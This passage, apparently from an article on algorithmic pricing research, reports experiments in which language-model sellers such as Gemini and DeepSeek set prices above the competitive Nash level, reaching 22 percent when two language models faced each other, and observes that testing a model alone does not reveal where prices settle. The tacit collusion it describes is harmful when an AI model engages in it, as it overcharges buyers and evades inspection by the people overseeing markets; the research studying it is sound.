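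In Lee's markets, part of the tendency did carry over from one set of rivals to another, as Gemini opened at 3.00 whichever models it faced. Final prices still depended on the other sellers. Keppo and colleagues paired their long-term DeepSeek seller with a Q-learning seller that had trained against another Q-learner. Prices averaged 2 percent above the Nash level when the Q-learner's policy was frozen and 8 percent when it kept learning, compared with 22 percent for two language models. An inspector who tested a model alone could find that it opens high, but could not tell where prices would settle.
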